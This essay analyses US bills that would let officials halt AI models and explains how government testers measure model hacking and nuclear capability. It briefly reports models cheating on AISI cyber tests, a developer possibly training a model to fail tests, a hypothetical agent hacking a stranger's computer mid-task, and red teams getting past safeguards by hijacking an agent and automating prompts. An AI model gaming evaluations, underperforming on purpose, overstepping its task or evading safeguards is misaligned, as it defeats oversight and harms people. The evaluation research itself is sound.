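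Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, and all other agencies would lose any power to suspend one (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). The department would need to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. This would protect a company from another Friday evening letter. But the government would find it hard to act on a new jailbreak before anyone knew how much damage it could do, and Anthropic, which drafted the threshold, would benefit from a high one.

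Other proposals would give the government more power than it has now. A bill introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would require developers of certain advanced models to get approval before deployment, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. This would be licensing in the ordinary sense. The AI Kill Switch Act is narrower. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that it covers systems companies already offer to others, so it would not apply to an unreleased model.

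| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | In House committees, with a revision under way |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Homeland Security Department | After a serious incident | In a House committee |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new AI department | Before deployment, by withholding approval | In committee |
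| Senate draft by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | The federal government, with details undecided | When it judges a model unsafe | No published text as of mid-September |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Risk above the damage or casualty threshold | Private draft, not introduced |

The senators behind the draft bill include Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks. Companies could go to federal court to challenge a decision to block a release, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The senators were also considering letting the Commerce Secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic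 Risks* (2026). They had not agreed on who would run the tests.

None of these proposals had become law by 4 December, when the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on what a final law should contain. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would let states keep stricter laws, but she had not released the bill's text by the end of the month. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

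Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will still need Republican votes, because most bills need 60 votes to get past a Senate filibuster and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry. He would also have to sign a bill limiting some of the freedom his officials used in June, unless enough Republicans joined the Democrats to override his veto.

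## What a test of hacking ability can show before release

Under most of these bills, an official would need evidence of what a model can do before stopping it. The NSA's director needs the same kind of evidence to label a model as covered. Most evidence of hacking ability comes from tests. The NSA's benchmark is classified, so the public results come mainly from UK AISI and CAISI, whose tests range from quizzes to attacks on a fictional company's entire network.

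### From quizzes to whole networks

The easiest test to run is a list of questions. Testers give a model hundreds of them, perhaps asking what kind of flaw a piece of code contains, and a computer marks the answers. But knowing a subject is different from being able to do the work. AISI has met this problem in chemistry and biology. Human experts scored 48% on its chemistry questions and 38% on its biology questions, and models have since far surpassed the experts in biology. The institute also tests whether models can write laboratory procedures and work out why an experiment failed, because a model needs more than knowledge to be as helpful as a trained researcher.

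In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the model must exploit a weakness in a small computer system to reach the flag, a random string of characters that testers have hidden there. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a set of 96 puzzles at four levels of difficulty. The easiest suit someone with a technical background and little knowledge of security. Apprentice puzzles call for one to three years' experience, practitioner puzzles for three to ten, and expert puzzles for more than ten.

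Testers connect the model to a program that runs commands for it on an isolated machine. The program sends the model the task and a record of what it has tried so far. The model proposes a command, and the program runs it and adds the output to the record. This repeats until the model submits the flag or uses up its budget. Testers usually set the budget in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

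Puzzles are artificial, so testers also use flaws in real software. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The testers tell the model about each flaw and see how far it gets, from making the program crash to running its own code on the target. That measures skill at exploiting flaws but not at finding them. Finding is harder to score because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real program, so when a model reports nothing, testers can't tell whether it missed a flaw or there was none to find.

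On a cyber range, the model has to link many such steps. UK AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking all of it over, and the institute estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the range does not test whether it could break in from outside.

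None of these tests measures how much a model helps a person. To measure that, testers would run an uplift trial, comparing people who attempt a task with the model to people who attempt it without. This comes closest to what officials fear, a criminal using a capable model, but it is slow because testers have to recruit enough people and give them enough time. UK AISI said in 2024 that it would try to run such trials, but all the public scores discussed below come from models working alone or with a tester's hints.

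### The first joint tests, in late 2024

The American and British institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that the British institute used 47 puzzles, 32 of them private so that the model was less likely to have seen the answers in training. A puzzle counted as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. The model solved 90% of the 29 easiest puzzles and 36% of the 14 at apprentice level, compared with 82% and 29% for the previous version of Sonnet. The American institute used Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from public competitions, and the upgraded Sonnet solved 32.5% of them.

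UK AISI's staff then helped Sonnet with some puzzles it had failed, to see how much help it needed. In one puzzle with three flaws, Sonnet regularly found two but could not exploit the third, which involved cryptography, even with extra hints. On another, testers gave it the right strategy and an outline of the code, but it still failed to write a working attack.

OpenAI's o1 followed in December. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) found that it solved 45% of Cybench in ten attempts, compared with 35% for the best of the other models. The average for a single attempt was about 35%. The testers roughly gauged each puzzle's difficulty by how long the first human team had taken to solve it in competition. No model solved any of the 16 puzzles that had taken the first team more than 75 minutes. Specialists from the NSA and CISA read records of the attempts and gave their opinions on how realistic the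 puzzles were and how the model might do at real tasks.

The two reports also show how unreliable such scores were. Sonnet solved 5 of 14 apprentice-level puzzles (36%) in the first report and 6 of 13 (46%) in the second. With so few puzzles, a single one shifts the score by about seven points. The o1 report gives o1's apprentice-level score as 46% in the summary but 36% in the detailed results. The institutes warned readers not to treat the results as a reliable comparison of models or as a judgment of whether either was safe to release.

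### The scores in 2026

Models improved so quickly that the puzzles became too easy. Before April 2025 no model could solve an expert-level puzzle. A year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Some of the improvement since 2024 comes from letting models work longer on each puzzle. AISI let the 2026 models use up to 50 million tokens on a hard puzzle, whereas o1 had to stop after 100 messages on Cybench.

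The ranges still showed differences between the models. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish "The Last Ones", in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. By July, UK AISI and CAISI had seen four publicly released closed models finish the range, as well as Moonshot's Kimi K3, which finished it once. The last column of the table gives a 95% confidence interval, a standard measure of how much chance could have affected a result.

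| Model | Reported in 2026 | Attempts that finished the range | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Kimi K3 | July | 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% |
| Most capable closed models | July | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 26–88% and 35–93% |

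By July the best American models were completing 28.5 steps on average, so this range too was close to its limit. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed it.

UK AISI also uses its puzzles to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, limited to 2.5 million tokens, would succeed 80% of the time at puzzles that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, a rate that would make the horizon nearly six times as long in a year, rather than nearly three times. Mythos Preview and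 GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

The growth looks real, but its exact pace is uncertain. The estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of the earlier models is left out, and METR's separate tests on software tasks give 4.2 months. However, AISI had timed human experts on only a little over a third of its puzzles and estimated the times for the rest. Only six puzzles would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. The longest would take 12 hours, so nobody can tell from these puzzles how long a task would have to be before Mythos Preview started failing.

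Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones also vary by test. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best closed models. AISI found it comparable on puzzles to Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier, but worse on the range than Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier. The results vary even more for Kimi K3. It finished "The Last Ones" about three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but on ExploitBench it never ran its own code on the target, while the most capable models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws. An official planning how long defenders have to patch should therefore check which skill the estimate covers. Defenders may have less than eight months to prepare for attacks on weak company networks.

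### What ten attempts can tell an official

A model's true success rate is the share of attempts it would win in a very long series, and testers have to estimate it from only a few. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a rate from about 26% to 88%. These intervals overlap for most of their length, so the two versions of Mythos Preview could have been equally good at this range. If both had a true rate of 45%, their results would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of comparisons with ten attempts each.

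UK AISI had other evidence that the newer version was better, because it finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier version had never finished it. Counting steps also helps, because an attempt that reaches step 30 shows more ability than one that stops at step 5, although neither counts as a success. But some steps are harder than others. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then got stuck.

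A short test can also miss an ability completely. Suppose a model finishes the range in one attempt out of ten on average. The chance that it fails three attempts is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, so a three-attempt test would detect the ability only 27% of the time. A ten-attempt test would detect it 65% of the time, and testers would need 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. If Kimi K3's true rate is 10%, a repeat of its test would have about a one-in-three chance of showing no successes.

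A model that succeeds once in ten attempts may be good enough for an attacker. The security company Irregular proposes judging models by cost per success, which is the cost of all the attempts divided by the number that work. A full attempt at "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At that price, a model with a 10% success rate would take over the network for about $850. This assumes that a failed attempt doesn't affect later ones, which is often wrong because a company that notices the first attempt may block the rest.

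Small samples are most likely to mislead when a model's true success rate is near a threshold. If officials label a model as covered when it finishes the range in at least half its attempts, a model with a true success rate of 40% should not be labelled. In a ten-attempt test, however, it would succeed at least five times, and so be wrongly labelled, 37% of the time. With a hundred attempts, that error would occur only about 3% of the time. The larger test would be affordable, at $85 per attempt or $8,500 in total.

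Even a hundred attempts at "The Last Ones" would give a precise success rate only for that range. The model might do much better or much worse on a network with different weaknesses. UK AISI had only two ranges in May. The real classified benchmark may contain many more tasks, which would make one lucky result less likely to decide the outcome.

### What thirty days leave out

Testers need time to prepare before they can start counting successes. In 2024 the two institutes first tried their tests on practice tasks and checked the results for faults. They then adjusted the instructions and tools, ran the full set of tasks, and checked everything again. With o1 they still found faults, so they went back to the practice tasks and then ran the full set a second time. If a team spent the first week of a thirty-day review preparing and the last week writing its report, it would have about two weeks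 for testing.

Those adjustments are a large part of elicitation, and they can change the score. While testing Sonnet, UK AISI found that a programming tool it had given the model was timing out and that the model was not receiving the name of the machine it was meant to attack. Fixing these faults raised the model's performance. The institute used only one design for the program that runs the model's commands and did not tailor it to particular tasks. An attacker who spends months with a model can try many designs. The institutes expected users to find better techniques after release.

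The computing budget has an even larger effect. According to METR (2026), the score alone is enough if it hardly changes when testers use more compute, but if it keeps rising, they have to take the amount of compute into account. Scores on hacking tests keep rising. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a team that stopped every attempt at 10 million would have concluded that none of them could do it.

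Larger token budgets also help models solve puzzles. UK AISI and Irregular ran some of their private tests with unusually large budgets, and models solved about 8% of AISI's puzzles only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. To show what this could mean for officials, AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles between four and five times over that range, and each doubling adds five or six points. On the same pattern, 100 million tokens would raise the success rate to about 35%.

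A larger budget helps a model hack because the model can check its own work. It can run an attack, see that nothing happened and try something else. On a set of medical questions, where a model gets little feedback of that kind, AISI found that every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

Larger token budgets also make progress look faster, because newer models make better use of them. For the best recent models, the time horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. The 4.7-month doubling time that UK AISI calculated with the smaller budget therefore probably understates how fast the hacking ability available to a well-funded attacker is growing.

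Longer tasks cost more to test. The institute estimates that a model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour and billions on one that takes a week. At the price of the Opus attempts, a billion tokens would cost about $850. Ten attempts at each of a hundred tasks of that size would cost $850,000, or about a twelfth of CAISI's yearly budget. Developers could cover this, and Anthropic has promised the government computing power for testing. Without such help, a small agency is most likely to cut short the hardest tests, which matter most for a frontier model.

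Testers may also be working on an unfinished model. The version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble using tools and formatting its output. The institutes wrote workarounds but warned that a better-prepared version might score higher. UK AISI said it did not have enough time to assess the upper limit of o1's abilities. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview performed better than the earlier one, and AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates. Results from early in a review may therefore be out of date by the time the model is released.

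### Why failure is weak evidence

If a model completes an attack without help and the test is marked correctly, it can carry out that attack. Failure is harder to interpret, because a model can fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. For example, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes "Cooling Tower" as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it in April because it got stuck in the ordinary office computing section of the test range, so the result did not show that it was poor at attacking industrial equipment. A month later, the newer version completed the attack.

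Some failures are the testers' fault. In 2024 Sonnet sometimes found the flag but submitted it in the wrong format because the instructions were ambiguous, and UK AISI had to correct the scores by hand. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports refusals and faulty tool use among 6,390 records of test attempts. When UK AISI and CAISI compared the American closed models with Kimi K3, they turned off the safeguards built around the American models to reduce refusals. DeepSeek V4 Pro also refused a few puzzles at first, but attempted them when the testers asked again.

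Still, officials can learn a good deal from some failures. Sonnet's trouble with the cryptographic flaw in 2024 was informative because the testers had found where it was stuck and given it hints. A failure is also more convincing when the model has had many attempts and its score has stopped rising as the budget grows. UK AISI is trying to work out the smallest budget at which a failure becomes informative. Testing this thoroughly takes longer than recording a zero, so a hurried review will tend to rely on unexamined failures, which are the least reliable kind of reassurance.

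Testers have to check successes too. In July AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber tests. A model that gets the flag by exploiting a mistake in the test, instead of the weakness the testers built, has not shown the skill they wanted to measure. Someone has to read the record of the attempt to tell whether this happened, which also takes up part of the thirty days.

### From a range to a defended network

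"The Last Ones" has no defenders to watch the network or disconnect a machine that starts behaving oddly, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The test's designers also put in a series of weaknesses that leads to the end, while a real network may have no such path. AISI therefore concluded from the April result only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

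Alarms could change the result a great deal. A model on the range can fail many times and still succeed. On a monitored network, a few failed attempts might alert the security team, so the model would need to get each step right without attracting attention. In 2024 UK AISI found that o1-preview, an earlier version of o1, could warn a user that a technique might trigger an alert and suggest how to avoid it, but giving that advice once is much easier than staying unnoticed through 32 steps.

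But real attackers have some advantages that the range leaves out. They can choose the weakest of a thousand companies, and a skilled human can take over when the model gets stuck. Many small organisations have nobody watching their networks, so the range may be fairly realistic for them.

The public evidence from real systems is thin. For two weeks in 2026, AISI had its staff use several frontier models to look for security mistakes in a working copy of its research platform, which runs in a defended cloud environment. They found several real problems, including a previously unnoticed one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. So the models' skills are useful outside specially built puzzles. But the staff had permission to search the system, while an intruder would have had to find the same mistake without being caught.

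Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* discusses the sceptics' objection that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on several hacking tests, yet its release did not lead to a catastrophe. The objection is a fair reason not to treat a range score as a forecast of disaster. However, the public uses GPT-5.5 with its safeguards on, and attackers may need months to work a new tool into their methods. A quiet few months could mean that the tests overstate the danger, that the safeguards work, or that the attacks have not come to light.

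UK AISI plans to answer part of the question by building ranges with active monitoring, software that detects intruders on each machine, and real-time responses to attacks. It also needs defended ranges because undefended ones no longer distinguish between the best models. A model that fails against one set of defences might still get past another, so testers would have to vary the defences as well as repeat the attempts.

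## What classified knowledge adds to a test

The designers of a defended range have to guess how the people guarding an important network behave, but the NSA would not have to, because it protects military networks. This is one argument for having people with security clearances (official permission to see secrets) test AI models. The strength of this argument depends on what the testers need the secrets for.

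### Three kinds of secret

Testers sometimes need classified information to judge a model's answer. For example, a physicist without a clearance may find a model's solution to a nuclear weapon design problem plausible, but only someone who knows how real weapons solve that problem can be confident that the solution would work.

In other cases, anyone can tell whether the model succeeded, and the classified knowledge is about threats and targets. For example, any observer can see that a model has broken into a certain kind of router, but an intelligence agency might also know that a naval base relies on that router, or that foreign hackers have tried and failed for years to break into it.

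Testers also keep exam questions secret so that models can't train on them. The questions may be harmless in themselves. One about a common programming mistake, for example, needs only ordinary confidentiality.

Classifying a test protects all three kinds of secret, which makes them easy to confuse. The Federal Register text of Executive Order 14409 calls for a classified process to measure hacking ability but does not specify which kind the process needs to protect.

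### Why a company cannot mark nuclear answers

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case in which testers need classified knowledge to judge a model's answers. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, the sensitivity of the information makes it hard for a private company to evaluate these risks alone. Its staff can ask a model about weapon design, but without classified knowledge they may not be able to tell a confident mistake from an idea that would work, or a published idea from a secret one. Asking an official doesn't fully solve the problem, because an official who confirms that an answer is correct may reveal a secret.

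The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier AI companies, says in its *Research Update* (2026) that without realistic information about threats, developers struggle to design tests or decide which results should worry them. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation suggests in *AI and Nuclear Security Governance* (2025) that this may be why developers have discussed nuclear weapons less than biological ones.

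In April 2024, specialists from the NNSA, which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, began trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They worked in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

The pilot programme was due to run until February 2025 and was extended to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in June 2024. The programme therefore did not depend on access before release. Anthropic did not disclose the NNSA's findings, so outsiders do not know whether either model's answers alarmed a weapons expert.

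### A filter built without passing on secrets

In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it and the NNSA had built a classifier to separate worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones. The NNSA could not share its secrets with Anthropic, which did not want to hand over its users' conversations.

After a year of testing Claude, the NNSA drew up a list of warning signs that a conversation might be about developing a weapon rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff read it, and they used it to build the classifier.

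To check the classifier, Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate more than 300 artificial ones, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Some were harmful and some harmless. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the labels were right. They then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

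This worked because the NNSA could identify a warning sign without explaining the reason for it. For instance, it might have listed two innocent-sounding subjects for Anthropic to watch for together, without saying what someone could learn by combining them. But the NNSA presumably had to leave a subject off the list if naming it would give away a secret, so the classifier may be weakest on the subjects that the government guards most closely.

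### What the detection rates leave out

The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that it labelled the other 5.2% as harmless. Of all its labels, 96.2% were correct. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful, since missing 5.2% of that share makes 3.8% of all the labels wrong. If there were 300 prompts, about 220 were harmful, of which the classifier missed about 11, and about 80 were harmless.

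Eighty harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare, because zero false alarms in 80 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 4.5%, using the same 95% interval as for the cyber ranges. Even at a much lower rate, most flags could be false, because most people who ask about nuclear matters mean no harm. If 100 of 100,000 nuclear conversations were harmful and the false-alarm rate were 1%, the classifier would catch about 95 of the harmful conversations but also flag about 1,000 innocent ones, so fewer than one flag in ten would be correct.

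The detection rate may also overstate how well the classifier works. Axios reports that Anthropic used the artificial prompts both to train the classifier and to test it. If the same prompts served both purposes, the classifier would probably do worse on new ones. Anthropic describes the prompts only as test cases.

When Anthropic tried the classifier on some of Claude's real traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations about Middle East news that involved nuclear weapons. A further step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. But they were deliberately using worrying prompts, so this is weak evidence about how it would handle someone who disguised their purpose.

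None of these rates measures what the model itself knows. A filter can catch 95% of questions about weapons whether the model behind it would have answered with workable designs or with nonsense. The NNSA's secret testing could help determine which of these the model would have produced.

### How much weapons knowledge matters

In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum held workshops with nuclear security experts and concluded that the main obstacle for a would-be attacker is getting high-quality nuclear material. A model that answered every design question correctly would not remove that obstacle. The Forum therefore suggests concentrating on whether AI could help someone steal material or sabotage a nuclear plant. For example, a model might work out a plant's layout from scattered public documents or write convincing false messages to its staff.

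The Forum wants tests for these dangers that use no classified information. Its members could then run the tests themselves without anyone needing to know how a weapon works. But the Forum also notes that details of how facilities are protected are often sensitive or classified, so this only partly avoids the problem. A tester who has never seen a plant's layout can't tell whether a model has deduced it correctly.

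The argument about material also applies more to terrorists than to governments. A country that already has suitable material may be held back by gaps in its design knowledge, which a model could help fill. In *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*, its budget request for 2027, the Department of Energy warns that adversaries could use AI to lower the barriers to acquiring nuclear weapons. It also wants to study what they could do by combining AI tools with open-source computer codes. Only testers who know what those adversaries are missing can judge how much the combination would help.

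Testers with the relevant classified knowledge still need computers. The federal Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to agencies' systems, explains in *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure* that limited AI infrastructure was preventing the NNSA from evaluating models quickly for nuclear threats. The fund is investing $28.4 million, starting in December 2025, but the NNSA must split this between AI, wildfire monitoring and a tool for assessing radiation emergencies.

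The NNSA has also asked Congress to raise the budget of its Nuclear Threat Science programme from $148 million to $200 million. The programme leads the agency's work on how AI affects weapons of mass destruction, but it also studies nuclear devices and reactors, and the request gives no separate figure for testing AI. One stated aim is to retain experts who can evaluate frontier models at the appropriate level of classification. These experts are hard to replace because they must understand both weapons and AI and be eligible for a clearance.

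### Whether hacking is like nuclear weapons

Testers can usually see whether a hacking attempt worked, for example whether a model took over a practice network, but they can't build a nuclear device to check a model's answer. Much of the skill needed for hacking can also be learned from public sources, such as manuals, competitions and published reports of old flaws. UK AISI has measured how well models hack without needing secret facts to mark the results. Its scores show large differences between models, so a classified test isn't necessary to find out whether one model hacks much better than another.

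Agencies know things about hacking that the public doesn't. Anthropic credits governments with deep expertise in areas such as cybersecurity. Two models might finish UK AISI's corporate range equally often and still perform very differently on a copy of a real military network, with its old equipment and its own alarms. An outside tester could build a network of the same size but would not know which details to copy.

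Agencies may also know what rivals can already do. Suppose a new model can break into a type of phone that has resisted all known attacks. If a foreign intelligence service secretly has a tool that does the same, releasing the model would give that service less than outsiders might think, although it could still help criminals. The release matters more if no rival has such a tool. Knowing whether one does would help the NSA's director set the threshold for a covered model, even if the test itself used only public material.

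Agencies could also check a model's discoveries against a list of secret flaws, which public testers lack. Suppose the NSA knows of 20 unpublished flaws in widely used software, and a model finds eight of them. The agency learns that the model can find 40% of a set of flaws it is very unlikely to have seen in training, and that those eight may not stay secret much longer. To keep the flaws from the developer, the agency would need to run the test on its own computers.

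Software companies could do something similar. Researchers report flaws to them, and they often fix the flaws before announcing them, so for a while they too have a private list. The NSA's list may include flaws that were harder to find, or that foreign spies are using, but the method doesn't require a security clearance.

Testing a model's hacking ability therefore depends much less on classified knowledge than testing its knowledge of nuclear weapons. Unclassified tests can measure most of its hacking ability, and agencies can add a smaller set of tests on the networks and rivals that only they know about. The 2024 tests of OpenAI's o1 were close to this arrangement, since NSA and CISA specialists reviewed the institutes' work on public puzzles.

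### When a model has seen the questions

Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which may include test questions and their answers. Suppose a test has 100 questions and a model can solve 40% of such questions without having seen the answers. If it has memorised the answers to 30 of them, it gets those 30 right and solves 40% of the other 70, or 28, for a score of 58%. If the threshold for a covered model were 50%, officials would label it a covered model only because it had memorised answers.

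This calculation assumes that the 30 leaked questions are a typical mix. The model's score could range from 40%, if it could have solved all 30 anyway, to 70%, if it would otherwise have failed them all. Officials can't work back from the score to the true figure unless they know which questions the model has memorised, and usually nobody does.

Testers can avoid the problem of leaked questions by writing new ones of the same difficulty and keeping them private, as UK AISI did with most of its puzzles in 2024. On 100 new questions, the model would score about 40%, though chance could easily move the result by up to ten points either way. If it scored 18 points higher on the old questions, that would also be good evidence of a leak. The people who write and run such tests don't need clearances, as long as nobody uses the questions to train a model.

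Leaked questions can also make a model look weaker than it is. A company that wanted to avoid the covered label could train its model to fail them. Testers therefore have to keep the questions from the developer as well as the public, which is difficult when the model runs on the developer's machines. They can run the model on their own computers, make the developer promise not to use its logs, or write new questions for each test.

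Classifying the questions would discourage leaks further, because people who disclose classified information can go to prison. But it would also leave fewer people able to write questions and catch mistakes in them, which is a serious drawback if the questions contain nothing dangerous.

### NIST's testbed

In July 2026, NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), an unclassified service that tests models on held-back questions. NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs AITE, which is separate from CAISI's agreements with developers. Organisations can submit unpublished data and a task to perform on it. Developers can submit models, and NIST measures how well they perform the task without letting anyone use the data for training. NIST (2026) describes itself as a neutral third party and says the service is also meant for data that its owners do not want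 to make public.

The questions are secret, but NIST plans a public leaderboard that names each model and gives its score on each task, with a measure of uncertainty.

NIST's *AITE Overview* lists the first three tests, none of which concerns national security: 641 trials on controlling quantum dots (tiny structures that can hold single electrons), 10,000 on variations in the human genome, and 3,000 on recognising public-safety emergencies in images. Chance would typically move a percentage score by no more than about one point in a test of 10,000 trials, compared with about ten points in a test of 100. The programme started with results from only one model, so it was too early to use it to compare models.

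A public leaderboard gives developers another way to learn about hidden questions. A developer could submit many slightly different versions of a model and keep the one with the best score. Some of that version's advantage would come from fitting that particular test, even though the developer never saw the questions. NIST could reduce this effect by limiting submissions or changing the questions regularly.

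NIST promises in its *FAQs* to protect data and models as controlled unclassified information, which agencies must safeguard even though it isn't classified. It also warns that results on a few tasks should not be expected to carry over to new ones. NIST hopes eventually to offer hundreds of tests and to handle sensitive operational data. A water company could then supply realistic questions about its control systems without publishing them or asking anyone to get a clearance. NIST has set no dates for the later phases, which depend on its capacity and on how many organisations take part.

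## Whether testing for dangerous ability misses how a model behaves

A test with secret questions can measure a model's abilities, but not how it will behave when nobody is directing it. Under Executive Order 14409, only hacking ability counts when the NSA decides whether to label a model as covered. The NSA could therefore cover a model that hacks very well but always stays within the limits its user sets, and leave out one that hacks slightly less well but breaks into a stranger's computer halfway through a job. The Congressional Research Service describes the order as continuing a shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting AI systems from cyberattacks.

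| | National-security testing | Safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | What could someone do with this model? | The same, and also whether its safeguards hold and whether it keeps to its task |
| Threat assumed | A human attacker | A human attacker or the model itself |
| Version needed | A reduced-safeguard version | That version for ability, the finished product for safeguards, and either one for behaviour |
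| Method | Puzzles, cyber ranges and expert questions | The same, plus repeated attacks on the safeguards and simulated jobs in which the model could overstep |
| Bad result | The model completes a serious attack | The safeguards fail cheaply, or the model does harm that nobody asked for |
| Who acts on it | The NSA's director, and the agencies and trusted partners that repair their systems | Mainly the developer, by retraining the model or strengthening its safeguards |
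| Who sees it | Officials with clearances, and the developer "as appropriate" | The developer, and sometimes the public |

### Which copy of the model to test

On 1 December 2026, UK AISI reported that two OpenAI models had taken over Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, in every run they finished. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter safeguards.

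Both responses make sense. The result shows defenders what they would face if someone got past the safeguards, but it doesn't show whether a criminal with an ordinary account could get the same help.

Testers need the finished product to see how a model will behave in use, because a developer's safeguards work in layers. OpenAI trains the model to refuse some requests, uses classifiers to screen its inputs and outputs, and looks for misuse afterwards. If testers attack the model alone, they learn only about the trained refusals. OpenAI tested the model alone for part of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and pointed out that its other protections make misuse much harder.

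OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. A tester with an unflagged account may therefore get fewer refusals than one flagged for earlier attempts, so a thorough test would use both kinds of account.

CAISI's 2025 work on ChatGPT Agent shows how layers of protection can affect a test result. OpenAI says the testers at first thought the two flaws they had found were useless to an attacker because other protections blocked their use. The testers then got past those protections by combining the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent.

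### Attacking the safeguards

UK AISI's red team automates much of its work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the team asking a model for instructions to make a lethal mixture. When the model refused, a program sent it thousands of questions and prompts until the model gave a list of materials and a recipe. The team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot at the time.

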